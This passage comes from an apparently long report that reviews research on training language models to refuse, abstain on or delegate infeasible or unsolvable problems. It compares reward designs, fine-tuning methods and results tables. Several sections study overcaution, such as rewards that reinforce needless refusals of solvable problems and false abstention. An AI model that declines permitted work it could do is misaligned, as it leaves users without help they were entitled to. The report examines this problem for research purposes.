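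*GRAIT* (2025) instead changes the loss by weighting each refusal example in proportion to e^(I/τ). The influence I is high if training on the example would help the model refuse unknown questions without making it refuse known ones, and τ controls how unequal the weights are.

The order in which models learn different kinds of refusal also matters. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse both harmful requests and questions they couldn't answer. When the models learned to refuse harmful requests first, their general ability and number of correct answers fell substantially, while the reverse order preserved both. Most chat models have already learned to refuse harmful requests, so a developer who then trains them to refuse infeasible tasks might see similar losses.

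### Who decides what is infeasible

For the selection method, GPT-4 chose which requests OpenLLaMA-3B should refuse, using a definition of what text-only models can't do. It didn't check what this small model could do. If a request needed only text but was too hard for OpenLLaMA-3B, the request kept its answer in the training data, and the model learned to attempt it.

A fixed definition also becomes outdated. An assistant with web search and the user's location can find a nearby shop that sells hammers, but a model tuned on these refusals might still decline. Labels based on a model's own results avoid this problem, but they normally require known correct answers. Zhang, Diao and colleagues tried a version without them, asking the model each question ten times and labelling the half of the questions with the least consistent answers "unsure". This rule labels half of the questions "unsure"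 regardless of whether the model knows 10% or 90% of the answers.

A developer could instead ask the model where its own limits are. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had five models write tasks that the models considered feasible or infeasible, then gave 800 of these tasks, in new prompts, back to the models that wrote them. The model could attempt each task or declare it infeasible and give a reason. The highest agreement between the original and new judgements was 80%. A task counted as consistent only if the model gave the same reason both times, so some of the disagreement was only about the reason.

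Kale and Nadadur call a model overconfident if it declines tasks that it had written as feasible, and conservative if it attempts tasks that it had written as infeasible. With O and C as the rates of these two reversals, their confidence balance is

(O − C) / max(O, C).

Positive values indicate overconfidence and negative ones conservatism.

| Category | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mistral Large |
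|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.66 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Context | −0.54 | −0.29 | 0.97 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Ambiguity | −0.58 | 0.80 | −0.16 | −1 | −0.95 |
| Ethics | 0.28 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| Time | −0.34 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.92 | 0.76 |

All five models claimed more ability when writing tasks than when attempting them. For example, one task that Claude 3.5 Sonnet called feasible was to write a story of exactly 200 words in which every third word is an adjective, every fourth has two syllables and no word is repeated. But the score measures only the direction of the reversals, not how often they occur. A model scores 1 if it never attempts a task it had called infeasible, even if it declines very few of those it had called feasible. GPT-4o and Mistral Large both score 1 for ability, although GPT-4o was consistent on 88% of these tasks and Mistral Large on 68%.

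The names of the two errors are also accurate only if the later verdict is right, and the study didn't check whether the models' answers were correct. Four of the five models count as conservative about context because they attempted tasks that they had written to lack necessary information. If the information really was missing, these models were too optimistic in attempting the tasks. A developer who built refusal data from such self-reports would get different labels depending on whether the model was writing the tasks or attempting them.

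Familiar wording may also make a model claim more ability than it has. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four models write tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they judged feasible, and confirm that judgement in a separate prompt. They then altered each task in three steps. Another model replaced technical terms with related ones, a translation program put the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and a script changed the numbers by about 15% and reordered lists. They tested 408 altered tasks per model.

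GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each called 79% of the altered tasks infeasible, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' confidence had come from memorized problems and solutions, which no longer helped once the details changed.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The researchers checked only 10% of the altered tasks by hand, and some changes could make a task impossible. For example, if a script alters each probability in a list by a different amount, the probabilities may no longer add up to one. The final prompt also required a solution, while the earlier check required only a verdict. *Line of Duty* had already found that models often change their verdict when they have to attempt a task, even an unaltered one. The researchers didn't test the original tasks with the final prompt, so it is unclear how many reversals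 the alterations caused.

The researchers also did not establish which judgement was wrong. If a model could solve both versions, its confidence in the original was justified and its mistake was refusing the altered task. Training it to refuse more often would then make the problem worse.

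## Training on unsolvable mathematics problems

Kale and Nadadur didn't establish whether their altered tasks still had a solution. With logic puzzles, a program can prove that no solution exists. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such puzzles and competition mathematics to train models to solve a problem if they can, declare it unsolvable if it contains a contradiction, and say "beyond my capabilities" if a solution exists but they can't find it. In this report's terms, the unsolvable problems are impossible, and the solvable ones the model can't solve are out of reach.

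The instruction-tuning experiments gave models refusals to copy, whereas Peng and colleagues used reinforcement learning.

### Making a problem unsolvable

The puzzles are mazes, Game24 (combine the given numbers to make 24), Hitori (shade cells in a grid until no number repeats in a row or column) and Hamiltonian paths and cycles (routes through a network that visit every point exactly once). To make an unsolvable maze, the researchers' program starts with a solvable one, blocks a junction that every valid path shares, and then searches to confirm that no route remains. The blocked maze looks like any other, so a model may have to explore much of it before finding that it has no solution.

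No program can check competition mathematics this way. For problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the researchers relied on language models:

1. DeepSeek-Reasoner solves the original problem, which confirms that the problem has a solution the model can work through.
2. It plans a contradiction, either by adding a condition that conflicts with the others or by changing a step of the solution so that it breaks a mathematical rule.
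3. A model writes a new problem in the style of the original that contains the contradiction.
4. DeepSeek-R1 tries to find the contradiction. If it fails, it sees the plan and judges the problem again.

One of these problems is to find the largest four-digit number that becomes a multiple of 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1, which is 5694. The model then has to divide this number by 1000 and add the quotient and the remainder, 5 + 694 = 699. The problem also includes the condition that the number and this sum leave the same remainder when divided by 7, but their remainders are 3 and 6. A model can do all the difficult work correctly and answer 699 without noticing the contradiction.

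The last step of the procedure is its weak point, because a model that has just read where the contradiction should be may agree too readily that it is there. The researchers checked the test problems by hand, but apparently not the training problems. The training set has 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable problems, of which only 82 are from AIME. The test set has 458 solvable and 441 unsolvable problems.

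### What each response earns

A correct solution or a correct verdict of "unsolvable" earns 1, and a wrong solution earns 0. Calling a solvable problem unsolvable costs 0.5. The reward for "beyond my capabilities" depends on how well the model does on that problem. The model attempts each problem 12 times, and declining earns

λ(τ − β),

where β is the share of the 12 responses that are correct, τ is a target accuracy and λ sets the size of the reward. Declining therefore earns something if the model's accuracy is below the target and costs something if it is above. The researchers raised the target steadily from 0.4 towards 1. By the end of training, after 320 steps, it had reached 0.88.

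The table gives the rewards for three invented problems. It assumes λ = 1, since Peng and colleagues give no value, and counts "unsolvable" as the correct response to the unsolvable problem.

| Problem | Correct responses | Correct solution | Wrong solution | "Unsolvable" | Declining, τ = 0.4 | Declining, τ = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 12 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.35 | 0.13 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
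| Unsolvable | 3 of 12 | none exists | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.63 |

Training uses GRPO. Suppose the 12 responses to the hard problem are one correct solution, eight wrong ones and three refusals. With a target of 0.4, the average reward is 0.16. The refusals earn 0.32, which is more than the average, so training makes them more likely and the wrong solutions less likely.

The success rate below which declining earns more reward than trying is lower than the target τ. If a model that nearly always attempts a problem succeeds with probability p, trying earns p on average and declining earns about λ(τ − p). Declining is therefore better only if p is below λτ/(1 + λ). For λ = 1, this threshold is half the target, so it rises from 20% to 44% during training.

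Refusals also lower β, because they count as responses that aren't correct. Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts but declines it nine times out of twelve. Its measured accuracy is then about 0.15. With a target of 0.88, declining earns 0.73 and trying earns 0.60, so the reward would reinforce the needless refusals.

### Raising the target

A higher target should make the model decline more problems, including some it could have solved. This would raise infeasible recall on out-of-reach problems and lower feasible recall. The model may also identify fewer unsolvable problems. When it detects a possible contradiction, answering "unsolvable" risks the penalty, whereas a high target makes "beyond my capabilities" a safe answer.

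The researchers compared fixed targets from 0.2 to 1.0 in short runs of 40 steps on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. From the lowest target to the highest, refusals rose from 10.4% to 16.3% of all responses, and correct responses, averaged over solvable and unsolvable problems, fell from 60.6% to 58.9%. If the extra refusals had been random, correct responses would have fallen by about four points instead of 1.7, so the extra refusals were mostly on problems the model would have got wrong.

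In full-length training, a fixed target of 0.4 gave 66.1% accuracy on solvable problems, 90.6% detection of unsolvable ones and 4.4% refusals. The rising target gave 69.4% accuracy, 87.5% detection and 6.9% refusals. The small drop in detection fits the reasoning above, though each result comes from a single run.

Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed target makes a model stop declining problems altogether once its accuracy passes the target. But they define β as the accuracy over the attempts at one problem, and β stays low on hard problems even as the model improves on others. Their argument would hold if β were the accuracy over a whole batch of problems.

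### Detection and refusal after training

The table gives the results before and after training, averaged over the seven test sets, with AIME also listed separately. The last column is the share of all problems, solvable or not, that the model declined as beyond its capabilities.

| Model and test | Solvable problems solved | Unsolvable problems detected | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, all | 43.4% → 69.4% | 38.8% → 87.5% | 5.9% → 6.9% |
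| Qwen3-4B, AIME | 67.9% → 69.6% | 14.8% → 40.4% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, all | 23.0% → 25.5% | 41.7% → 76.4% | 3.1% → 9.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 38.3% → 35.4% | 21.2% → 28.7% | 0% → 3.2% |
| Llama3-8B-Distill, all | 15.9% → 51.3% | 34.6% → 58.9% | 34.5% → 8.5% |
| Llama3-8B-Distill, AIME | 35.0% → 43.3% | 39.4% → 44.7% | 6.8% → 3.3% |

On some puzzles, the larger Qwen model clearly learned to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. On Game24, it solved 81% of the solvable problems and detected 17% of the unsolvable ones before training. After training, it solved 94.5% and detected 99%. Answering "unsolvable" more often could not by itself have raised both rates.

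The smaller model's high detection rates are less convincing. After training, it detected 95% of the unsolvable easy mazes but solved none of the solvable ones, and it almost never declined. It may have called most mazes unsolvable. The results don't include the share of solvable problems that a model wrongly called unsolvable, so feasible recall is known only where the model solved nearly everything.

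Competition mathematics was much harder. The trained Qwen3-4B still missed about 60% of the contradictions, and much stronger models did no better. Gemini 3 Pro solved 95% of the solvable AIME problems but detected only 21% of the unsolvable ones, and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning effort detected 42.5%. Some of the gain also carried over to Zebra Logic, a logic puzzle that wasn't in the training data, where Qwen3-4B's detection rose from 69% to 87%. But the model solved only 8.8% of the solvable puzzles, so this increase too could partly reflect a tendency to answer "unsolvable".

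The reward for declining hard problems had much less effect. On AIME, Qwen3-4B never output "beyond my capabilities" before or after training, although it got about 30% of the solvable problems wrong. It declined mostly on Hamiltonian paths and cycles, as it had before training. The refusals there were well placed; on Hamiltonian cycles, for example, the trained model solved 41% of the solvable problems and declined about half, so it gave few wrong responses.

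GRPO can't reinforce a response that the model never produces, which probably explains the AIME result. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) reports the same obstacle, because its untrained models never refused. To overcome this, it replaces the final answer in failed attempts with a refusal. The model then trains on these examples, with a reward of 0 for the refusal and −1 for the wrong answer.

*REIN* (2026) rewards "I don't know" only if none of the model's sampled attempts is correct, which is a stricter condition than Peng and colleagues use. Its models still attempted 86% to 91% of questions on average, and their accuracy on the attempted questions rose by 6.6% to 14.2%. But, as with R-Tuning, this accuracy leaves out the questions the models declined.

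### Removing the penalty or the unsolvable problems

To find out what produced the gains, the researchers trained versions for 120 steps without the unsolvable problems, without the penalty for wrongly saying "unsolvable", or without either.

| Training problems | Penalty | 4B solved | 4B detected | 1.7B solved | 1.7B detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 43.4% | 38.8% | 23.0% | 41.7% |
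| Solvable only | No | 57.7% | 62.6% | 22.2% | 68.8% |
| Solvable only | Yes | 65.2% | 44.4% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Both kinds | No | 60.6% | 84.8% | 21.6% | 85.0% |
| Both kinds | Yes | 62.6% | 81.5% | 24.2% | 74.2% |

Adding unsolvable problems to the training data raised detection of such problems by 16 to 70 points and changed accuracy on solvable problems by less than three points. The penalty made the models solve slightly more problems and detect fewer unsolvable ones, whichever problems they trained on. When the training data contained only solvable problems, answering "unsolvable" always incurred a penalty of 0.5, and the 1.7B model almost stopped giving that answer. Peng and colleagues call this capability collapse.

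They justify the penalty with a calculation. Suppose a model at the start of training solves only 10% of solvable problems. Without a penalty, saying "unsolvable" earns more on average than trying whenever the chance that the problem is unsolvable exceeds 9%. A penalty of 0.5 raises this threshold to 37.5%. The researchers expected a model trained without the penalty to end up calling every problem unsolvable, but the versions trained on both kinds of problem without it solved only two or three percentage points fewer of the solvable ones. In 40-step runs, raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 improved accuracy on solvable problems by only 0.9 percentage points and cut detection of unsolvable ones from 75.8% to 69.4%.

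None of the reported versions removes the reward for declining. The researchers compared their method with TruthRL, an earlier method that also rewards refusals, and concluded that TruthRL declines too much and loses accuracy. For the 1.7B model, TruthRL's refusal rate was 18.6%, compared with 10.6% for their own reward without unsolvable problems or the penalty. But their accuracy figure averages solving and detection. The two versions solved almost the same share of solvable problems, 22.9% for TruthRL and 22.2% for theirs, so the whole difference in accuracy came from detecting unsolvable ones.

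### Losing the habit of refusing

Most reinforcement learning on mathematics uses only solvable problems. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) studied how this affects refusals. They trained four small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on about 40,000 competition problems. Every prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer received a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or a refusal received 0, so refusing a solvable problem was never better than guessing.

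All four models refused unanswerable questions less often after this training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The researchers report that refusal rates could fall by more than 80%.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, usually by deleting a necessary fact or making it vague. Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's problems and found that about 87% were unanswerable, so the training also rewarded some refusals of answerable problems. The table compares ordinary training with training on the 10% mix.

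| Model | Refused: unanswerable word problems | Refused: unanswerable factual questions | Correct: school mathematics (GSM8K) | Correct: 2023 competition (AMC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

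A small share of unanswerable problems was enough for the three larger models, while the 1.5B model needed 30%. A 1% share had little effect on any of them. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of unanswerable questions, but its average accuracy on answerable ones fell from about 55% to 45%. Some of that loss may come from training on half as many solvable problems rather than from wrongly refusing to answer. The competition test has only 40 problems, so its figures are rough.

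Because training included only mathematics, Song and colleagues take the results on factual questions as evidence that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But they tested refusals only on factual questions that have no answer. A model that refuses 99% of those might also refuse many questions it could answer.

The Qwen models in Peng and colleagues' experiment seem to contradict the finding, because training on solvable problems alone, without the penalty, made them detect more unsolvable ones. The Llama model's detection rate, however, fell from 34.6% to 4.1% under the same conditions. That training still rewarded "beyond my capabilities", so it wasn't purely answer-only. A model that gets better at searching a maze may also get better at noticing that no route exists, whereas getting better at calculation doesn't help it notice that a word problem lacks a number.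 The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes the evidence as disputed, citing work in which reinforcement learning alone tended to increase made-up answers, while supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduced them.

### Refusals in the 2026 experiments

A later experiment supports the main finding and measures false abstention. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on examples of answers and refusals, then trained it with reinforcement learning on Song and colleagues' problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. The model received a penalty of 1 for declining an answerable problem and a reward of 0.3 for declining an unanswerable one, or the full 1 if it also identified what was missing.

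| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Full method without unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Full method without the penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

When trained without unanswerable problems, the model almost never declined a problem, answerable or not. With the full method, it declined far more unanswerable problems than with fine-tuning alone and only slightly more answerable ones, so the method improved its judgement. The penalty for false abstention mainly changed how readily the model declined. The average of the two recalls (the share of answerable problems attempted and the share of unanswerable ones declined) was about 73% to 74% with or without the penalty.

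Liang and colleagues' claim that the gains don't come at the expense of answerable problems holds when their model is compared with the original, but the version trained without unanswerable problems scored ten points higher on the answerable ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off. Changing the reward for "I don't know" controlled the balance between accuracy and wrong answers, and moderate rewards did relatively little harm, especially to larger models.

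Even after reinforcement learning, a model may notice that a question can't be answered and answer it anyway, as Liu and colleagues found for reasoning models. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used another model to find such cases from the reasoning. After ordinary GRPO on questions with missing premises, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking declined to answer 63.6% of such questions, up from 21.1%. But it recognized in its reasoning that information was missing in 77.8% of them, so it still answered at least 14% despite having noticed.

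To correct this, Gu and colleagues trained models to state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop at once if it isn't. The trained models then refused nearly every time they detected a gap in a question. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) instead gives the highest reward for asking for the missing premise, less for an answer that states its assumptions, and less still for abstaining.

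Judging early whether a problem can be solved works when the missing information is noticeable from the start. A model that judges early would probably miss a contradiction like the one in the problem about 5694, which appears only after the model has found the number.

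## Training a model to solve or delegate

A model that judges a problem too hard can pass it to a stronger model instead of refusing. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Haoyan Yang, Reza Shirkavand and colleagues trained small open models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it before they start on an answer. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same problems and labels. Every problem has a known answer, so the infeasible ones are solvable but too hard for the model.

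### What untrained models choose

The researchers first prompted models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, to choose "solve" if they believed they could solve the query and "delegate" if they believed it needed a more powerful model. These models had not been trained to make this choice. The 490 test problems were 300 school problems from GSM8K, 100 competition problems from MATH-500 and 90 from AIME.

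Every model chose to solve more problems than it got right in a separate attempt, and some chose to solve nearly all the problems. This is the usual optimism, but these overall rates don't show whether the models delegated the problems they were more likely to get wrong.

### Labels, examples and rewards

To label the training problems, the researchers had each model attempt every problem five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was correct. For the science questions, which are multiple choice, the researchers required three correct attempts and shuffled the options each time because a model can guess the right option. The training data had 2,260 mathematics problems and 3,266 science questions.

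They tried three kinds of example output for supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

- The bare label contains only the correct decision.
- For the model's own rationale, the untrained model sees the correct decision and writes a justification, which the decision then follows.
- For the teacher's rationale, the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B writes the justification in the first person, as if it were the small model.

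The writer of either kind of rationale already knows the decision, so the examples may teach a model to justify decisions better than they teach it to make them.

In the version that uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own rationale and decision, and gets a reward of +1 if the decision matches the label and −1 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model can produce the answer, unlike in ordinary RLVR, which rewards correct answers and can make models overconfident.

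A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all its responses, 16 in this case, contain the same decision. Untrained Qwen3 models nearly always chose to solve, so the researchers began with a short warm-up on only the problems whose 16 responses included both decisions. With the warm-up, Qwen3-8B delegated 64 of the 490 test problems and had a macro F1 of 0.77, compared with six problems and 0.49 without it.

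Problems that the model should delegate made up 62% to 70% of the mathematics warm-up set, compared with 20% to 34% of the full training data. So the untrained models already switched between solving and delegating mostly on problems they couldn't solve, though they rarely delegated them.

### Judgement and solving ability after training

The table gives the macro F1 for six models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo2 families. The figure in brackets is the share of the model's original solving accuracy that it kept.

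| Model and subject | Untrained | SFT, bare label | SFT, own rationale | SFT, teacher's rationale | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 0.53 | 0.40 (11%) | 0.68 (92%) | 0.69 (73%) | 0.80 (99%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.51 | 0.41 (13%) | 0.65 (95%) | 0.64 (96%) | 0.80 (101%) |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.49 | 0.76 (89%) | 0.66 (99%) | 0.68 (102%) | 0.77 (101%) |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 0.51 | 0.73 (84%) | 0.67 (98%) | 0.60 (106%) | 0.75 (101%) |
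| OLMo2-7B, mathematics | 0.74 | 0.30 (2%) | 0.84 (97%) | 0.83 (93%) | 0.89 (102%) |
| OLMo2-13B, mathematics | 0.67 | 0.28 (3%) | 0.78 (50%) | 0.79 (72%) | 0.89 (101%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 0.46 | 0.49 (37%) | 0.61 (90%) | 0.55 (81%) | 0.67 (102%) |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 0.42 | 0.31 (21%) | 0.60 (87%) | 0.64 (88%) | 0.64 (102%) |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 0.45 | 0.50 (49%) | 0.58 (92%) | 0.62 (94%) | 0.62 (102%) |
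| Qwen3-14B, science | 0.45 | 0.20 (7%) | 0.61 (93%) | 0.60 (95%) | 0.57 (100%) |
| OLMo2-7B, science | 0.55 | 0.44 (1%) | 0.66 (89%) | 0.65 (77%) | 0.69 (107%) |
| OLMo2-13B, science | 0.54 | 0.42 (5%) | 0.61 (76%) | 0.64 (61%) | 0.66 (100%) |

RLVR had the highest macro F1 in nine of the 12 rows and tied for it in two. The exception was Qwen3-14B on science, where training on either kind of rationale did better but reduced the model's solving accuracy by 5% to 7%. For the two larger Qwen models on mathematics, bare-label SFT came within 0.02 of RLVR. In both subjects, RLVR's scores fell as the Qwen3 models got larger. The researchers don't explain why. One possible reason is that the larger models' responses to a problem agreed more often, which left less for GRPO to learn from.

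Bare-label SFT destroyed most of the solving ability in 10 of the 12 cases. A model that has learned to answer every question with a single word may well keep doing so when a user asks for a solution, though the researchers didn't test this explanation. SFT used a learning rate ten times that of RLVR, so the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

### Why the model has to be tested again

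Training can change the ability that the model is supposed to judge, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' experiments with refusals. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems. Fine-tuning teaches it to say that it can solve exactly those 60, but afterwards it can solve only eight of them. All of its decisions match the original labels, which gives a macro F1 of 1. But it is wrong about the 52 problems that it can no longer solve, so judged by its new ability, only 48 decisions are right and its macro F1 is 0.42.

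Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues therefore had each model attempt the test problems again after training and scored its decisions against the new results. They tracked how the original and new labels diverged as Qwen3-4B made three passes over the science data. Under bare-label SFT, the model's decisions increasingly matched the original labels rather than its current ability, and its solving accuracy collapsed after the first pass. Under RLVR, agreement with both sets of labels rose.

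Average accuracy can also stay constant while a model becomes able to solve some problems and unable to solve others. To check for this, the researchers labeled which problems Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B could solve before and after RLVR. On average, 4.5% of the labels changed. Repeating the five attempts with an unchanged model would have changed about 5.4% by chance, so there is no sign that RLVR altered which problems the models could solve. The test could have missed a change of up to two or three percentage points.

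The loss of ability matters only if the same copy of the model has to both decide whether to delegate and solve the problem. A developer with enough memory could keep the original model as the solver and let the fine-tuned copy decide. Bare-label SFT might do much better in that arrangement, because the copy learned to predict the original model's abilities.

### The right number of yeses for the wrong problems

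After SFT on the teacher's rationales, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. However, only 79.0% of its decisions to solve or delegate were correct, compared with 81.8% if it had chosen to solve every problem.

The researchers don't report recall for each kind of problem, but the counts below follow from their other figures. A problem counts as "solvable" if the trained model solved it in at least one of five new attempts, so the totals differ between models.

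| Model and training | Solvable problems it kept | Feasible recall | Unsolvable problems it delegated | Infeasible recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, teacher's rationale | 351 of 401 | 88% | 36 of 89 | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B, RLVR | 367 of 377 | 97% | 63 of 113 | 56% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLVR | 338 of 352 | 96% | 82 of 138 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B, RLVR | 373 of 384 | 97% | 53 of 106 | 50% |

The SFT model delegated 50 problems that it could have solved and chose to solve 53 that it couldn't. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the share of problems it chose to solve was close to the share it could solve. The gap was larger after RLVR, when Qwen3-4B chose to solve 85% of the problems but could solve only 77%. However, 87.8% of its decisions were correct, and both recalls were higher than after SFT, so RLVR made the model better at choosing which problems to solve.

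The RLVR models still overestimate what they can solve. They almost never delegate a problem they could have solved, but they attempt 41% to 50% of the problems they cannot solve. A user who mainly wants to avoid failed attempts would need a model that delegates more often.

### Gentler forms of fine-tuning

SFT might have done worse only because it damaged the models. The researchers tested this with milder versions of SFT on the two smallest Qwen3 models:

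- One version used the better of two learning rates, the original and one ten times lower.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) left the original weights fixed and trained small matrices added to them.
- A penalty discouraged the model from drifting away from its original outputs.
- A mixed version also trained the model on its own correct solutions, in equal number to the decision examples.
- Another version used the same warm-up problems as RLVR.

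They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the frozen model's internal activations after it reads the question. The table gives averages over three runs, again with retained accuracy in brackets.

| Method | 1.7B, mathematics | 4B, mathematics | 1.7B, science | 4B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate | 0.64 (72%) | 0.67 (97%) | 0.58 (85%) | 0.60 (89%) |
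| LoRA | 0.73 (99%) | 0.62 (100%) | 0.51 (100%) | 0.54 (100%) |
| Drift penalty | 0.63 (91%) | 0.66 (98%) | 0.60 (92%) | 0.59 (90%) |
| Mixed with solutions | 0.63 (95%) | 0.75 (100%) | 0.55 (82%) | 0.61 (96%) |
| Same warm-up as RLVR | 0.69 (72%) | 0.71 (97%) | 0.59 (82%) | 0.65 (89%) |
| Probe | 0.70 (100%) | 0.71 (100%) | 0.55 (100%) | 0.56 (100%) |
| RLVR | 0.84 (100%) | 0.85 (103%) | 0.66 (101%) | 0.67 (102%) |

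LoRA preserved the models' abilities almost completely but still fell well short of RLVR, so damage to problem-solving ability can't fully explain RLVR's lead. The lead is large in mathematics but small for Qwen3-4B on science, where SFT with the same warm-up came within 0.02 of RLVR.

But all five fine-tuned versions were trained to copy the teacher's rationales rather than bare labels, which had been the best SFT targets for the two larger Qwen models on mathematics. The comparison most likely to narrow the gap, a gentle version of bare-label SFT, is missing.

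RLVR's mathematics scores also rose from 0.80 in the main experiment to 0.84 and 0.85 here, a larger change than the difference of about 0.01 between repeated runs. The batch size and other training settings had changed, so differences of about 0.05 between methods may reflect those settings rather than the methods themselves.

### Better judgement or a lower threshold?

A developer can make an untrained model delegate more by requiring a higher stated chance of success, but RLVR does more than move this threshold. The researchers measured the probability that untrained Qwen3-4B gave to "Yes" when asked whether it could answer each question, and chose the threshold that gave the best macro F1 on 500 training questions. On the mathematics test, this scored 0.52, compared with 0.47 for delegating at random and 0.80 for RLVR. The signal was too weak for any threshold to come close to RLVR's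 score.

The probe's score of 0.71 shows that the untrained model's activations contained far more information than its stated probability did. Training seems to have taught the model to use some of that information.

A model could also do well on the mixed mathematics test by learning that AIME problems are hard and school problems are easy. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled each model's decisions among problems from the same source, keeping the share delegated from each source the same. Qwen3-4B's macro F1 averaged 0.70 after shuffling, compared with 0.80 for its real decisions and 0.51 before training. A model that recognized only the source could therefore have achieved about two thirds of the improvement. Across the six models, the real decisions scored 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the shuffled ones, so each model had also learned something about individual problems.

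A model might also solve an easy problem in its rationale before saying that it can. Qwen3-1.7B wrote about 305 tokens per mathematics problem, which is enough to solve many school problems. When the researchers asked for the decision before the rationale, its macro F1 on mathematics stayed at 0.80. On science, it fell from 0.67 to 0.62, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 0.65 to 0.61. Most of the learned judgement therefore doesn't depend on working through the problem first.

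If a user has enough compute for full attempts, agreement between answers is often a better guide than RLVR. Self-consistency, a standard method, samples several answers and measures how many match the most common one. With five answers from untrained Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.78 on mathematics, just below RLVR, and 0.75 on science, where RLVR scored 0.64. With OLMo2-7B on science, self-consistency scored 0.76 and RLVR scored 0.69. RLVR's advantage on science is that it takes less compute, since Qwen3-4B needed fewer than 200 tokens per decision and did not have to generate solutions.

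### Changing the label rule

The results were similar under several definitions of "solvable". When one success was enough, RLVR's macro F1 on mathematics ranged from 0.78 to 0.82 across different numbers of attempts. It was 0.83 when the definition required three successes out of five. Models trained with different thresholds also did about equally well when a single new attempt decided whether a problem was solvable.

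### New problems and new subjects

Training on science carried over well to mathematics, where Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.79 and Qwen3-4B scored 0.78, almost as high as after training on mathematics itself. Training on mathematics carried over less well to science. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.63, but Qwen3-4B scored only 0.51, slightly below SFT with either kind of rationale.

Bare-label SFT did much better on mathematics after training on science (0.68 and 0.75) than after training on mathematics (0.40 and 0.41), probably because the science examples left more of the models' mathematical ability intact. This fits the idea that bare labels teach models a usable judgement of which problems they can solve but damage their ability to solve them.

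On Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems that wasn't in the training data, Qwen3-4B chose to solve rather than delegate 90.7% of the easiest problems and 5.8% of the hardest. It had evidently learned to respond to differences in difficulty among problems from the same source. Its macro F1 was 0.67, lower than on the original test.

The hardest transfer test used 722 Python problems to test models trained only on mathematics or science. Before training, the models delegated at most two of these problems. After training, they delegated between 58 and 124, and the best macro F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.41 to 0.63 for Qwen3-4B. In the hardest group of problems, where the models solved at most 18%, they chose to solve 11% to 33% themselves after training.

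These scores leave much room for improvement. The reported rates imply that the trained models kept 96% to 98% of the coding problems they could solve but delegated only 20% to 35% of those they couldn't. Shuffling their decisions lowered macro F1 by far more than chance would explain, so the decisions were better than random.

### When delegating helps

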